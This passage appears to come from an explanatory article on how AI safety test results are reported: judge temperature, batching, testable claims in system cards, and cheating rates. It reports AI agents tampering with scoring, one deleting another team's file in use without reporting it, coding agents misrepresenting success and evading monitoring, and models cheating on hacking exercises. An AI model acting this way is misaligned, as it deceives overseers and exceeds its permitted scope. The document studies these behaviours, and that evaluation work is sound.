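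To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases from the first study. Of these, 22 changed label again with the standard software, but none did with software that keeps the order of additions fixed. This is good evidence about the cause in those three small models on one kind of server. Larger models and other servers may behave differently, and only one person reviewed the 63 changes.

A rate of 0.16% is small compared with sampling error, which has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in a test of 1,000 prompts with a 5% failure rate. Batching matters more when a report claims that a model never fails, or describes its answer to a single prompt. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and software that users will get. Comparing a model's wording between batch sizes is a useful quick check, because the models whose wording changed most tended to have the most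 label changes (a correlation of 0.91).

### The judge has a temperature too

A report that gives the tested model's temperature may leave out the judge's. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. When Tamba repeated the judging 20 times, the verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail.

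Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduced these flips but did not eliminate them. When Tamba forced greedy decoding, one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts in repeated runs. Tamba tested these items because they were hard to judge, so most answers in an ordinary test should get more consistent verdicts.

A few unsteady verdicts can still decide a result. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the judge finds no failures, and the judge has a 10% chance of failing each of seven answers but always passes the rest. The model passes 48% of the time if the judge gives one verdict per answer, and 94% of the time if each answer is decided by the majority of five verdicts.

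Other measurements show judges becoming less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at T = 0, but as little as 70% of the time at T = 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The typical spread of the scores for one answer rose from 0.07 points at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, so this noise affects pass-or-fail results more than rankings based on several scores.

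Greedy decoding also hides a judge's uncertainty, because it turns a 55% chance of a "harmful" verdict into a near certainty. A report is more informative if it gives the number of verdicts per answer and the share of answers that received conflicting verdicts, as Tamba recommends.

### When the provider fixes the temperature

Testers cannot choose the temperature for some of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, called for one run at temperature 0 and three at each model's default, but some reasoning models did not accept temperature 0. A report on such a model should state that the provider fixed the sampling settings, and give the exact model version, the reasoning level and the test dates.

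Judges have the same limitation. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so a tester cannot run either as a judge at temperature 0. The tester can average several verdicts, or use an open model with software that makes its verdicts repeatable. But an open model may be a worse judge, and it would then make the same mistakes each time.

### Which documented safety claims can outsiders test?

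Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's behaviour, its risks and the results of its tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) counted the safety claims that outsiders could test by sending prompts in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The study covered claims about self-harm and mental health, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias.

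Of 56 claims, 29 were testable (20 of 31 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 of 25 for GPT-5.5). Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned behaviour users cannot observe or tests outsiders cannot reproduce. Six concerned a single component in isolation, such as a safety filter, and three could not be settled objectively by any prompt. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because the cards cover different subjects and the researchers' software found only 10 of the 15 relevant sections.

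A testable claim can still be too vague to disprove. One card includes the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts" even without elaborate tricks. One case of compliance would fit this claim, and a thousand refusals would not contradict it, because "occasionally" does not specify a rate.

Claims can also be unclear about which prompts they cover. In a passage about BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias, the Claude Opus 4.8 card reports that the model did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues treated this as a general claim, so when the model answered a different kind of request with a list of slurs, they counted the answer as a counterexample. A reader who takes the claim to be only about BBQ would disagree. The card could have prevented the dispute by naming the prompts in the claim.

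The researchers then looked for prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests. The 97 prompts they selected tested only 17 of the 29 testable claims. Both models refused more than 95% of these prompts. The researchers also sent 1,836 automatic rewordings, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. In 312 cases, a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a reworded version.

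Three people read all 312 cases and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in most of the rest the model had not really complied. Among rewordings of requests that the model had refused, the failure rate drops from 9.1% to 0.6%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because nobody read the answers that the judges had passed.

Repeating the test did not expose these mistakes. The researchers sent each of the 312 flagged prompts four more times, and the judges labelled about 80% of the new answers as compliance. Error bars based on such repeats would have been narrow but centred on the wrong number.

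The prompts covered nine claims that a failure to refuse could disprove, and the 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of them. When claims are worded as absolute statements, many of them can be false even if the overall failure rate is low.

### What do published cheating rates disclose?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results from the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The front page defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

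*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each agent attempting every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The tracker's front page links to separate pages about its methods and each test. The table compares what a reader learns from the front page alone with what Moshood and colleagues disclose in their full paper:

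| | Gray Swan's front page | Moshood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and truncation | Not given | Provider defaults; GPT-5.5 does not accept a temperature while reasoning |
| Prompts and their source | 25 scenarios by Gray Swan's researchers, kept private | 97 prompts from a public benchmark and 1,836 rewordings |
| Answers per prompt | Not given (five per variant, according to Faisal) | One, plus four repeats for flagged prompts |
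| Judge | Not given | Majority of three named models; people checked the flagged cases |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Agreement between reviewers, but no error bars for failure rates |
| Spread between prompts | Not given | Number of original prompts with a confirmed failure |

Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot judge how closely the scenarios resemble real work.

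With only 25 scenarios, the spread between them matters a great deal. An average of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheats rarely in all of them. The whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could come from two scenarios. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is 62.8%, a gap so large that it must have cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra in at least 16 scenarios.

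Readers can also misunderstand what a percentage counts. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but the test had only 25 scenarios, so cheating in one of them would be 4%. The 0.8% is the average share of runs in which the model cheated.

A similar problem affects estimates of cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, contrasts a new audit of 22 models with two earlier ones:

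| Audit | Cheating rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% | All recorded runs |
| Meerkat | 3.4% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis, standard instructions | 37.1% | Successful runs |

Kouremetis's rate is more than 100 times NIST's, but it is a share of successful runs only. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating. That is still about 50 times NIST's rate. Differences in the choice of models and in how each audit looked for cheating could explain part of the gap.

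The instructions also had a large effect, with a strict warning against cheating reducing a different measure, the overall tendency to cheat, from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being warned, but the study's 1,518 runs amount to one attempt for each combination of model, task and instructions. With only 23 tasks, an increase of one or two cheating runs could easily be chance.

Some reports are more open about their judges. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines cheating as going outside a task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. The institute used a language model to find cases and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. It describes its rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases, but this is right only if the model misses more cases than it wrongly flags.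 NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which makes false flags less of a concern.

A rate is easier to interpret when the report states where its prompts came from. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. If the sessions were independent, the sampling error for each rate would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. Whether the rates apply elsewhere depends much more on how similar other programmers' sessions are to these.

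### One result, written twice

Suppose a developer reports that a model summarised software test logs accurately 99.6% of the time. Readers cannot tell whether the logs were easy, how many answers the testers sampled, or who decided what was accurate. An informative version of the same invented result might read:

> In November 2026, the testers drew 500 prompts at random from the previous month's requests for a summary of a log that contained a failed check. They sampled ten answers to each from a named version of the model, at the provider's fixed settings. A judge model assessed every answer three times, and two people read each answer it flagged at least once. They confirmed 20 false summaries among the 5,000 answers, a rate of 0.4% (95% interval: 0.1% to 0.9%). In a separate check, the judge flagged 47 of 50 summaries known to be false. Of the 500 prompts, 492 produced no confirmed false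 summaries, six produced one each, one produced five and one produced nine. The test did not cover agents that run the software checks themselves.

The interval comes from resampling whole prompts. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would have given 0.3% to 0.6%, which is too narrow because two prompts produced 14 of the 20 false summaries. The developer can examine those two logs to see what they have in common.
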